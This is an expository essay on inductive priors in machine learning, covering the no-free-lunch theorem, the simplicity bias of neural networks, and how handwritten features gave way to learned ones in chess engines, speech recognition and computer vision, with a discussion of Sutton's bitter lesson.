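# Handcrafted Priors and Learned Features: How Machine Learning Moved Design Choices from People to Machines, and What That Means for Human Control

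## What an inductive prior is and where people build one in

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The examples alone never determine how the program should handle a new case. Countless rules would correctly label the same thousand photographs of cats and dogs but disagree about the next one. A system's inductive prior is whatever makes it favour some of these rules over others. Most of the literature calls this an "inductive bias".

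In the early decades of the field, people supplied most of the prior themselves by writing down what they knew about chess, speech or images. Since then, they have increasingly left it to data and computation. The computer scientist Richard Sutton called the moral of this shift "the bitter lesson". Machines now also produce some of the learning rules, network designs, task sequences and training data that people used to choose. Researchers disagree about how this affects human control over the finished system, and the disagreement is largely about where in a learning system a prior can sit and who put it there.

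### The parts of a learning system

Suppose a shopper wants to predict whether a mango is good. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe each mango by two numbers: its colour, from dark green to dark brown, and its softness, from rock hard to mushy. These numbers are features, meaning that they are computed from the raw object and the system bases its answer on them. Here a person chose the features, but a system can also learn its own. Given only the pixels of a photograph, it can learn to compute intermediate quantities, some of which may track ripeness even though nobody asked for that.

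Neural networks are the systems that learn features best. A network consists of many simple arithmetic units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's output feeds into the next. The architecture is the fixed part of the network, meaning the number of units and which ones connect to which. An architecture defines a family of functions from inputs to answers, and setting the weights selects one function from that family.

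Training is the search for good weights. It needs an objective, which is a quantity to raise or lower, such as the number of mangoes the network gets wrong (in practice, a smoother stand-in for that number). It also needs an update rule, usually stochastic gradient descent. Starting from random weights, this method repeatedly works out on a small batch of examples how the objective would change if each weight moved a little, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. A low error on the mangoes already tasted is worth little by itself, because the shopper cares about generalisation, which is how the trained system behaves on mangoes it has never processed.

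### Why no learner can do without a prior

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the basic argument in the 1980 paper *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Mitchell argued that a program can never generalize beyond its examples if it tests rules only for agreement with them, because rules that agree on those examples will disagree on everything else. Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples, a definition that Gordon and desJardins quoted and broadened in a 1995 survey.

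Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from whether it is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. These three features give eight kinds of bowl, and each kind can be tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. Suppose someone has tasted six kinds and found all four cold ones bad and both hot, dull ones good. Only four functions fit these results, and they differ only on the two kinds nobody has tried.

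| Remaining function | Hot, bright, no smell | Hot, bright, reeking |
|---|---|---|
| A: tasty if hot | tasty | tasty |
| B: tasty if hot, unless both bright and reeking | tasty | not |
| C: tasty if hot and either dull or reeking | not | tasty |
| D: tasty if hot and dull | not | not |

For each of the two untried bowls, two of the four functions give "tasty" and two give "not", so the eater has learned nothing about those bowls from tasting the other six. Any pair of guesses about them is entirely right under one function, half right under two, and entirely wrong under the fourth.

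Assuming that the answer depends on only one bit breaks the tie, because it leaves only A, which predicts that both bowls are tasty. A weaker assumption, that the answer depends on at most two bits, would not break the tie, because A and D would both remain and they predict different answers for both bowls.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the general version, now known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Its conditions matter, because people often quote the result without them. Take a finite set of inputs with yes/no labels and a training set that leaves at least one input out. Count errors only on the inputs left out, with a wrong answer costing one and a right answer costing nothing. Then average over every possible target function, giving each the same weight. Under those conditions every learning algorithm has the same expected error,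 exactly one half:

$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim \text{uniform}}\big[\text{error on unseen inputs}\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The equality holds even for perverse methods. Cross-validation is the standard practice of holding back some data and keeping whichever method does best on it. Its performance, averaged in this way, equals that of anti-cross-validation, which keeps whichever method does worst.

The theorem's weak point is its uniform average over functions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, drawing on earlier critics, note that giving every function equal weight amounts to assuming that past examples carry no information about new ones, so the theorem describes a universe in which learning is impossible. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that the theorem was never meant to recommend a uniform distribution, which serves only as a tool for proving things about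 other distributions. Wolpert adds that knowing the real world is not uniform does not, on its own, tell anyone which algorithm to use, because it could be non-uniform in a way that makes the preferred algorithm do badly.

The case for priors needs only a weaker result, which doesn't use the uniform average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state that any procedure that goes from data alone to a conclusion does badly in some situation where another procedure does well, so no such procedure suits every situation. They also observe that many standard methods take the prior as an explicit second input. The user supplies a family of candidate functions along with the data, and learning theory guarantees that the method will do nearly as well as the best member of that family, but the user must still choose a family that contains a good function.

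### Hard and soft priors

A hard prior makes some solutions impossible, while a soft prior only makes them less likely. Read as a hard prior, "one bit only" admits eight of the 256 oatmeal functions (counting the two that ignore all three bits). If the truth is D, the first hot, bright bowl will taste bad, and no admissible function will fit what the learner has tasted. A soft version would rank functions by how many bits they use, fewest first. The learner would start with A and, after the same bad bowl, move on to D, which needs two bits, rather than C, which needs three.

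Researchers recognized the problem with hard priors early. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) pointed out that a program with a fixed language for describing concepts cannot learn any concept that language cannot express. As part of the remedy, they proposed a framework in which the program would revise this prior by extending its own language.

What hard priors buy is economy. With fewer candidates to eliminate, a learner needs fewer examples. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that soft priors can get most of this economy without the risk. The running example is curve fitting. A quadratic has only three adjustable coefficients and cannot follow a complicated curve. A 15th-order polynomial can follow nearly anything, noise included. Wilson keeps the 15th-order polynomial but adds a penalty to the objective that grows with the order of each term:

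$$\text{loss} = \text{misfit to the data} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2,\quad \gamma > 1$$

Here $w_j$ is the coefficient on the $j$-th power. Higher powers are penalised more, so the fit uses them only when they are needed to match the data. Wilson tested all three models on three problems of different complexity, with varying amounts of data, and the penalised polynomial always matched or beat the other two. This is a toy example, but Wilson also cites work on neural networks in which a soft preference for a symmetry often did as well as a built-in one, and did clearly better when the symmetry held only approximately in the data.

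### The simplicity preference of neural networks

Large neural networks seem to have very little hard prior. In classical learning theory, as Sterkenburg and colleagues describe it, there is a guarantee that depends on capacity, which is roughly how flexibly a family of functions can fit arbitrary labels. The lower the capacity, the closer the error on new examples is guaranteed to be to the error on training examples. Modern networks have so much capacity that the guarantee puts no useful limit on the gap. They can memorise randomly labelled images, yet when trained on real labels they fit the training set perfectly and still do well on new data, so something other than limited capacity must be leading them to functions that generalise.

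In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) looked for an inductive prior in a network before any training. Their small network had seven yes/no inputs, two layers of 40 units, and one yes/no output. Seven bits make 128 inputs and 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, nearly all of which this network can express. They set the weights at random, up to ten billion times, and counted which functions came out. Some functions turned up over and over, whereas there would be almost no repeats if all functions were equally likely. The frequent functions were simple, meaning that a standard compression method could shrink their table of 128 answers to very little. The team estimated that the probabilities of different functions span 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion samples can show only about ten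 of those directly, and the rest of the estimate comes from extending a fitted curve.

This left open whether the preference causes good generalisation or only accompanies it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by weakening the preference. In networks built from a particular kind of unit, drawing the initial weights from a wider spread makes the preference for simple functions weaker. They trained strong-preference and weak-preference networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance. The strong-preference network generalised much better than the weak-preference one on simple targets, but both did poorly on very complex ones. Experiments with handwritten digits and small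 photographs showed the same pattern.

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weakened network gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability. That was not enough, because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$, so complex functions outweigh simple ones unless the prior on each function falls about as fast, like $2^{-K}$. The prior in ordinary networks happens to fall at about this rate. The paper addresses why large networks generalise at all, but leaves open why one generalises better than another. Mingard and colleagues suspect that much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4 comes from further priors that the update rule introduces.

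Does a simplicity preference explain the success of neural networks, or just give it a name? Wilson thinks there is a real explanation and points to an old theorem. For errors scored between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

where $R(h)$ is the expected error of function $h$ on new data, $\hat{R}(h)$ its error on $n$ training examples, and $P(h)$ the weight that a prior gives it. A function that fits well and has high prior weight comes with a good guarantee, however many other functions the network could have expressed. If the prior gives more weight to functions with short descriptions, simple functions get the good guarantees.

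Sterkenburg and colleagues object that appeals to the simplicity of a single trained model aren't backed by a theorem connecting that simplicity to generalisation, and that the familiar word "simplicity" makes this gap easy to miss. Wilson's bound doesn't really close the gap, although it may seem to, because it holds for any prior fixed before the data arrive. A prior that favoured complicated functions would give them the same guarantee whenever one of them fitted the data. The bound is tighter when the prior matches the world, but someone still has to show that it does.

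Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give evidence that real datasets tend to be simple, in that they compress well, whereas data drawn uniformly at random almost never do. They also reshaped tables about advertising clicks and airline delays into pictures and fed them to networks designed for images. The networks still generalised, although the tables had no spatial structure. Untrained language models with random weights also favoured simpler number sequences. If most problems people care about are simple in this sense, one broad soft prior can serve for many of them. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert had already answered an earlier argument from compressibility by noting that it assumes a particular prior, which the theorem allows.

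The sharpest criticism comes from Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*. The title refers to an idealised predictor, proposed in 1964, that considers every pattern a computer could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Mingard and colleagues suggest that neural networks are related to it. Sterkenburg replies that no computer can run the ideal predictor, and that any predictor a computer can run will fail on some sequence, which can be built by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. Real networks therefore do not inherit the ideal predictor's optimality. Finding that a network's prior resembles a compression algorithm is, in Sterkenburg's phrase, only "a starting point", because researchers must still find out which kinds of data suit that prior.

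Preferring simple solutions is known to fail in some cases. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem is probably a shortcut, a superficial cue that works on the training data and similar test data but fails when conditions change. Some alignment researchers also use the preference for simplicity to infer what goals a trained model might acquire, which is much more speculative.

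### Where a person can put a prior

A person can build in a prior at seven places. The oatmeal case shows how the belief "only temperature matters" could be built in at each.

- Input features: record only the temperature, so colour and smell never reach the system.
- Architecture: leave out the connections from colour and smell.
- Objective: keep those connections but add a penalty for large weights on them.
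- Update rule: take bigger steps on the temperature weight, so that among fits of equal quality training tends to reach one that leans on temperature.
- Curriculum, the choice and order of examples: begin with bowls that differ only in temperature.
- Data: add examples in which colour and smell vary at random while the label follows temperature.
- Choice of model: train many networks and keep one whose answers ignore colour and smell.

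As described here, the first two are hard priors and the rest are soft. Textbooks stress architecture. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) introduces inductive bias as implicit in a network's architecture, then extends the idea to learning algorithms. For soft priors, *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) lists penalties, extra terms in the objective, and skip connections, which let a signal bypass part of the network. Architecture can therefore carry a soft prior too. Data can carry very elaborate ones, since a researcher can write a belief about the world as a program that generates training examples.

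Engineers usually pick an update rule for speed, but it also carries a prior. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that different update rules lead the same network to qualitatively different solutions, and that designers should use this deliberately, as they already do with architecture. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports a case from financial forecasting in which the update rule determined which function the network learned, even though the test errors were statistically indistinguishable.

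Choosing the model that does best on held-out data is also a prior. Wolpert points out that scientists argue about nearly every other prior but never about this one, even though nobody has managed to write down what it assumes about the world.

A prior can also move from one of these places to another. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, apply the same small set of weights at every position, so shifting the picture shifts the output in the corresponding way. This property, called equivariance, is a hard prior in the architecture. Wilson describes how to move it into the objective by taking a network with unrestricted wiring and penalising any weight a convolutional network would lack and any difference between weights it would share. This expresses the same belief about images as a soft prior. Wilson also cites the surprising result that vision transformers, whose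 architecture does not impose this symmetry, can be more equivariant to shifts after training than convolutional networks, in which small sampling artefacts disrupt the built-in symmetry.

Design influence, meaning how far people's deliberate choices determine what the trained system does, is the useful measure for questions of control, rather than the amount of prior in the system. The simplicity preference is a very strong prior, but nobody had deliberately chosen it for the networks in which Valle Pérez and colleagues discovered it, which had been in use for years. An engineer who switches update rules to save time may also change what the network learns without intending to. Someone who deletes a handwritten feature and then assembles training data so that the network will learn the same feature keeps most of their influence, even though the system has one fewer handwritten feature.

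## From written rules to learned features in chess, speech and vision

Chess programmers have publicly replaced handwritten features with learned ones and measured the effect of each change. Since the 1950s, their programs have had the same two parts, a search and an evaluation. The search tries out moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on until time runs out. The evaluation scores how promising each position is where the search stops. The program then works backwards from these scores to choose a move, assuming that each side always picks its best one. Most programs speed this up with alpha-beta search, which skips lines of play that cannot change the final choice. No program can search a normal game to the end, so the quality of its moves depends heavily on the evaluation.

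### Chess, from Deep Blue to Stockfish 19

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated chess positions using about 8,000 features. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen quotes a paper by three of the machine's designers that describes one feature. A rook is worth more on a file (a column of the board) that no pawn blocks, but if the blocking pawn might capture an enemy pawn, the designers gave the rook about half the value of a clear file. They considered this detail critical in the second game of the match. Other features came from experts who had studied the games that Deep Blue's predecessors lost.

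Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, counts Deep Blue as a victory for massive search over human understanding of chess, and recalls that the researchers who had tried to capture that understanding "were not good losers". Deep Blue searched around 200 million positions a second on custom chips. Nielsen objects that it was a hybrid, and just as much a triumph of expert chess knowledge. Nielsen describes the machine more accurately, but Sutton's account holds up as a comparison with rival programs that relied on more understanding and less search. Kasparov only played against search and knowledge combined, so we can't tell from the match how much each contributed.

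Nearly twenty years later the strongest programs still followed this plan. Stockfish, a free program that won the main computer championship in 2016, evaluated a position $s$ by adding up weighted features:

$$v(s)=\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s)$$

Each $\phi_i$ measures one thing, such as how freely the pieces can move or how safe the king is, and $w_i$ is how much it counts. People chose the features and set the weights, partly by hand and partly with automatic tuning. The search also used chess knowledge. For example, if a player could skip a turn and still have a very good position, the program usually stopped examining that line, because having to move is rarely a disadvantage in chess.

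Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, threw all of this out. Their program AlphaZero, which they built at the AI lab DeepMind, has a neural network that takes in the board and produces a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a forecast of the result, $v$, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network starts with random weights and the program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 800 simulated continuations, steering towards moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried much. The share of simulations that begin with each move, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, is a better guide than $\mathbf{p}$ because it reflects some looking ahead. When the game ends with result $z$, training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower

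$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the forecast towards what happened, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards the results of the search. The third mildly penalizes large weights. The improved network then plays the next games, which improves the searches in those games.

AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips. It overtook Stockfish at fast chess after four hours. In a match against Stockfish at a minute a move, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's chips and Stockfish on 64 threads of ordinary processors, so the match compared complete systems and did not isolate the effect of the learned evaluation.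 The same method, with almost the same settings, also beat the champion program at shogi (Japanese chess), winning 90 games and losing eight.

Silver and colleagues list the game knowledge they kept in AlphaZero. They gave it the complete rules, which it used to simulate moves and score finished games. They laid out its input as a stack of grids matching the board. They used the typical number of legal moves to set how much randomness to add for exploration, and the typical length of a game to decide when to call a long one a draw. They also chose a convolutional architecture, which they admit suits Go better than chess. Go's rules are the same everywhere on the board and concern neighbouring points, whereas a queen can cross the whole chessboard in one move.

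AlphaZero's designers even left out the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing about the game. The earlier program AlphaGo Zero used this symmetry by training on eight versions of every position. AlphaZero did not, because chess lacks the symmetry, yet it won 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) singles out this result, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the programs differed in other ways and DeepMind eventually trained AlphaGo Zero for far longer. It does show that AlphaZero could reach the level of the three-day version without using the symmetry.

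The Stockfish developers made a cleaner comparison possible in August 2020, when they added a learned evaluation and kept the same alpha-beta search. The new network's inputs are basic, essentially which piece stands where. They trained it on the scores that moderately deep searches had given to millions of positions, so it probably absorbed much of the handwritten evaluation it was about to replace. It runs quickly on ordinary processors because a move changes only a few inputs, and the program recalculates only the parts of the network that those inputs affect. In 60,000 fast games against the handwritten version, the learned version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. It scored 63% of the available points, which corresponds to an advantage of about 93 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. In another 40,000 games, with more time and more processor threads, the advantage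 was 89 Elo points.

Stockfish's network worked very well with alpha-beta search, even though Silver and colleagues had suggested that AlphaZero's network might have succeeded in chess because of a different kind of search. AlphaZero's search averages the evaluations of many positions, which lets the network's errors cancel, while alpha-beta search can pass the single worst error all the way up to the final choice.

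Stockfish 12 made the network the default later in 2020. By August 2023 the handwritten evaluation was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, and the developers deleted it from the code. Stockfish 16.1, in 2024, was the first release without it. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, one poster called the removal a very bad idea because the old terms matched the concepts in strategy books and a person could adapt them to their own level of play.

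Handwritten features then came back as inputs to the network. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, added inputs called threats. According to the developers' note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025), a threat input is roughly a pair of pieces in which the first attacks the square the second stands on. Volunteers took more than half a year and over 11,000 messages to design these inputs, which gained about 14 Elo points in a test on one type of processor. Stockfish 19 dropped the redundant threat inputs and added new ones for pairs of pawns. Its training data consists of hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela, an open-source project modelled on AlphaZero. People therefore still decide that the engine should compute threats, but they no longer assign each threat a value, as Deep Blue's designers did for a rook behind a pawn.

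### Speech recognition

Speech recognition went through this change earlier and more gradually. In the 1970s DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Sutton says many entrants relied on knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. A typical phonetic rule might be that a short silence followed by a burst of noise is probably a *p*, *t* or *k*. According to Sutton, the winners were statistical methods that used hidden Markov models and much more computation.

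A hidden Markov model treats a word as a chain of states, often three for each phoneme. At every step of about a hundredth of a second, the speaker either stays in the current state or moves on to the next, and each state makes some sounds more probable than others. Given a recording, the system searches for the words that maximise

$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{words})\times P(\text{words})$$

The first factor is the probability of the sound given the words, and the second is the probability that someone would say those words. Systems learned both from recordings and text instead of relying on phonetic rules. People still wrote the pronunciation dictionary, specified the chain of states and designed the acoustic features, which they usually modelled on human hearing.

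Sutton's account slightly oversimplifies the contest. Harpy, the Carnegie Mellon program that came closest to the sponsor's targets in 1976, stored a handwritten grammar and pronunciations in one large network of states and searched it for the best match. Like Deep Blue, it combined human knowledge with search. Later developments fit Sutton's account better. Around 2010, neural networks took over estimating how well a snippet of sound matches each state. Researchers then trained single networks to go from sound to text, with no dictionary or chain of states in between.

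### Vision, from handwritten gradients to learned filters

Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced the histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG, in 2005 to find pedestrians in photographs. It is a good example of a hand-designed visual feature because every step is simple arithmetic.

Suppose a pixel's left neighbour has brightness 50 and its right neighbour 90, while the pixel above has 60 and the one below 90. The horizontal difference is 40 and the vertical difference is 30. Together they form an arrow of length $\sqrt{40^2+30^2}=50$, pointing about 37° from horizontal. The arrow's length measures how sharply the brightness changes, and its direction indicates which way an edge runs.

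The method next divides the image into cells of 8 × 8 pixels. Each cell has nine bins for directions from 0° to 180°, centred on 10°, 30°, 50° and so on. The length of each pixel's arrow is split between the two nearest bins, so the example pixel adds about 33 to the 30° bin and 17 to the 50° bin. The method then groups the cells into overlapping blocks of 2 × 2 and rescales the 36 numbers in each block to a standard overall size. A window of 64 × 128 pixels has 105 blocks, which makes 3,780 numbers. Learning happens only after these steps, when a simple classifier learns a weight for each number.

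Each step rests on an assumption about images. Taking differences assumes that edges matter more than absolute brightness. Pooling votes within a cell assumes that an edge's exact position doesn't matter much, and the rescaling assumes the same about contrast. SIFT, which David Lowe introduced in 1999, uses similar histograms but computes them only around distinctive points in the image. It also measures directions relative to the dominant one at each point, so rotating the photograph hardly changes the result. Its standard version describes each point with 128 numbers.

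The first step of HOG is already a convolution. The program slides the three numbers (−1, 0, 1) across the image, multiplies them by the pixels underneath and adds up the results. A convolutional network does the same with larger filters, but its designers leave the numbers blank:

$$y_{i,j}=\sum_{a,b} w_{a,b}\;x_{i+a,\,j+b}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ is the filter's output, and the weights $w$ are trained by gradient descent along with the rest of the network. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so they can respond to combinations of edges, then to textures and parts of objects. The designers fix locality (the sum covers only a small patch around each position) and weight sharing (the weights $w_{a,b}$ are the same at every position $(i,j)$).

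These two restrictions greatly reduce the number of weights. In AlexNet, the first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, which makes about 35,000 weights. Without weight sharing, the same layer would need about 105 million. If every unit also connected to the whole image, the layer would need about 44 billion.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet in the 2012 ImageNet contest, which supplied about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The contest counted an error when the correct category was not among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which trained classifiers on handcrafted local features. The winning entry averaged the predictions of several networks, some of which had trained on extra images, but a single network trained without those images still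 had an error rate of about 18%. Many of the filters in the network's first layer had learned to detect edges at various angles, much like the filters people had been writing by hand, and others responded to patches of colour.

Convolutional networks had read handwritten digits well since around 1990. AlexNet applied the same idea to photographs in 2012, with more labelled data and faster graphics processors. Besides convolution, its designers built in the assumption that shifting or mirroring a photograph doesn't change what it shows, by training the network on shifted and mirrored copies.

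### Vision without most of convolution

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues tested how much of this fixed structure a network needs. They adapted the transformer, an architecture designed for text, to images with as few changes as possible. Their Vision Transformer cuts a picture into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, and handles them like the words of a sentence. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels becomes 196 patches.

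Its main operation is attention. From each patch the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Patch $i$ then collects information from every patch $j$, weighted by how well its query matches the other's key:

$$A_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),\qquad \text{new}_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

The softmax turns the matches into positive weights that add up to one, and $d$ is the length of the query and key lists. Even in the first layer, a patch in one corner can use information from a patch in the opposite corner, which no convolutional filter of ordinary size can do. To distinguish positions, the network adds a learned list of numbers to each patch. When training starts, these lists carry no information about which patches are neighbours.

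People still cut the picture into patches, use the same weights for every patch, and rearrange the position lists by hand when they switch to a higher resolution. The network has to learn everything else about the layout of a picture from the data, and it did learn much of this. After training, nearby patches had similar position lists, as did patches in the same row or column. Some parts of the attention mechanism had come to concentrate on nearby patches, as a convolution does, while others took in most of the image from the first layers on. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried a two-dimensional position scheme of their own design, but it brought no significant gain.

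Learning all this takes data. After training on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, the Vision Transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than similarly sized ResNets, the standard convolutional networks. When a small transformer and a comparable ResNet were trained on subsets of a larger collection, the transformer did much worse with 9 million pictures but better with 90 million or more. The largest transformer, trained on about 300 million pictures, gave the right category as its first guess for 88.55% of ImageNet test pictures. The best ResNet trained on the same collection reached 87.54% and needed about four times as much computation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

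That conclusion combines two claims, that data can replace a built-in prior and that the prior becomes a handicap. Later work supports the first much better than the second. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) pointed out that comparisons between convolutional networks and transformers had also varied the training procedure and many small design details. In that study, a ResNet updated step by step with design choices from transformers, but still built only from standard convolutional parts, competed well with transformers on all the major benchmarks.

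In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) then trained a convolutional network with the amount of computation that only transformers had been getting. They used an unchanged 2021 architecture and about 4 billion labelled pictures. They estimated computation in hours on one core of Google's TPU-v4 chip.

| Network | Type | Core-hours of training | Correct first guesses on ImageNet |
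|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

A small change to the final stage of training raised the convolutional network's accuracy to 90.4%. Its error on held-out pictures kept falling along a straight line on logarithmic axes as computation grew, with no sign that locality and weight sharing were holding it back. The differences in accuracy between it and the transformers are tiny, though the comparison is imperfect because the transformers' core-hours are estimates and Smith and colleagues had tuned their network for this particular chip. They also grant that transformers may be more practical for systems that handle text and images together.

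*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a much broader comparison, using a different measure: how well the internal features of more than 600 vision networks predict recordings from the brains of monkeys and people looking at pictures. With little training data, the architectures differed sharply. A network with feedback connections modelled on the visual system did well almost immediately, while Vision Transformers lagged. With more data the gaps shrank, and some transformers overtook the feedback network. However, the match to the brain recordings levelled off for all the architectures, so the gaps may have shrunk partly because every architecture hits a ceiling. A network can also predict brain activity well without being the best at recognising objects.

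### The bitter lesson, premise by premise

Sutton's essay, published a year and a half before the Vision Transformer, argues from the fact that the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers usually plan as if their computing power will stay fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But over slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it pull ahead. Sutton identifies search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to improve without limit as computation increases.

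The essay then makes four historical observations. One is that researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their programs, which the histories of chess, speech and vision strongly support.

Building human knowledge into a system usually helps in the short term, though Sutton's claim that it "always helps" is too strong. Convolution clearly helped on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, and expert features helped Deep Blue, but a hand-designed two-dimensional position scheme did little for the Vision Transformer.

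Sutton's most contested observation is that built-in knowledge stops helping in the long run and "even inhibits further progress". HOG and Stockfish's old evaluation fit this well. The convolutional networks of Smith and colleagues don't, because they kept improving with computation as fast as the transformers did. This is probably because HOG's designers fixed what the system computes from the pixels, whereas convolution fixes only where each filter applies and leaves its content to training. Smith and colleagues still say that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", since computation and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible architectures. That lesson is milder than Sutton's, because built-in structure can matter less and less without getting in the way.

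These experiments don't test Sutton's other argument for the stronger claim. He argues that time researchers spend adding knowledge is time they don't spend on general methods, and that the added knowledge makes programs more complicated and harder to scale. Stockfish 19 remains the strongest engine in competition and gained up to 44 Elo points over its predecessor from handmade inputs, better training and other changes together, so the half year spent on threat inputs for 14 points isn't clear evidence for his argument.

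Finally, Sutton observes that breakthroughs eventually come from the opposing approach of scaling up search and learning. The best example is AlphaZero, whose designers deliberately left out almost everything they knew about chess. AlexNet is a weaker example because it scaled up learning inside a structure that people had designed for images.

Nielsen mainly objects to the word "ultimately" in Sutton's claim that general methods are "ultimately the most effective". It could mean five years or a hundred, so it gives no guidance to someone choosing a method today. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that Deep Blue would have easily beaten an AlphaZero built in 1997. Rough arithmetic supports the guess. Each of the 5,000 chips that generated AlphaZero's games could perform about 92 trillion simple operations a second, while the fastest supercomputer of mid-1997 could perform about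 one trillion. AlphaZero's nine hours of self-play would have taken around 400 years on that machine, so anyone who wanted to beat Kasparov in 1997 was right to write features by hand.

Nielsen also suspects that Sutton's examples are biased towards problems that people find hard to write rules for. He notes that better algorithms from human insight have contributed far more to factoring large integers than faster chips have. In some areas of physics, people know the exact symmetries of the problems they study. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says some of these problems are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but workable once the symmetries are built into the network. Danilo Rezende, a DeepMind researcher, adds that the bitter lesson applies more where such knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Researchers have since measured how much built-in symmetry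 helps in work on proteins and molecules.

Sutton concludes from this history that, because the contents of minds are endlessly complex, researchers should stop building in their ideas about space, objects or symmetries, and build in only the methods by which a system can discover such things for itself. His own example from vision fits this advice poorly. He writes that modern networks have discarded edges and SIFT features and use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", but convolution is itself an idea about space and symmetry. People came up with it, partly by studying the visual systems of animals, and it worked extremely well for decades. The Vision Transformer later moved closer to what Sutton recommends, although people still decide how it divides images into patches.

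### Are language models an example?

Many people have used Sutton's essay to justify training ever larger language models. In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, asked Sutton whether they were right. Sutton saw both sides. Language models use massive computation and improve with it, at least until they run out of internet text, but they also build in lots of human knowledge, because that text records what people know. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would then be another example of the bitter lesson.

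Patel replied that human text could supply a good prior, because a model that starts from it will get some answers right and further training can then reward those answers. Sutton disagreed, saying that a prior has to be a first guess about something the learner can later check. Sutton argued that a language model trained to predict text has no goal in the world, so nothing that happens after it answers can show it that the answer was wrong. When pressed, Sutton conceded that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but said that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad" because people get locked into it.

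The history of Go supports Sutton here. The first AlphaGo learned from records of human games, and its successor AlphaGo Zero became stronger by learning only from self-play. But Go has exact rules that let a program simulate any game and score it without error, and AlphaZero depended on them. Most tasks that people give to language models can't be scored this way. Mathematics problems often can, and Patel pointed out that models that began with human text had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, closer to planning than to learning about the physical world, but the result is still a counterexample to "always".

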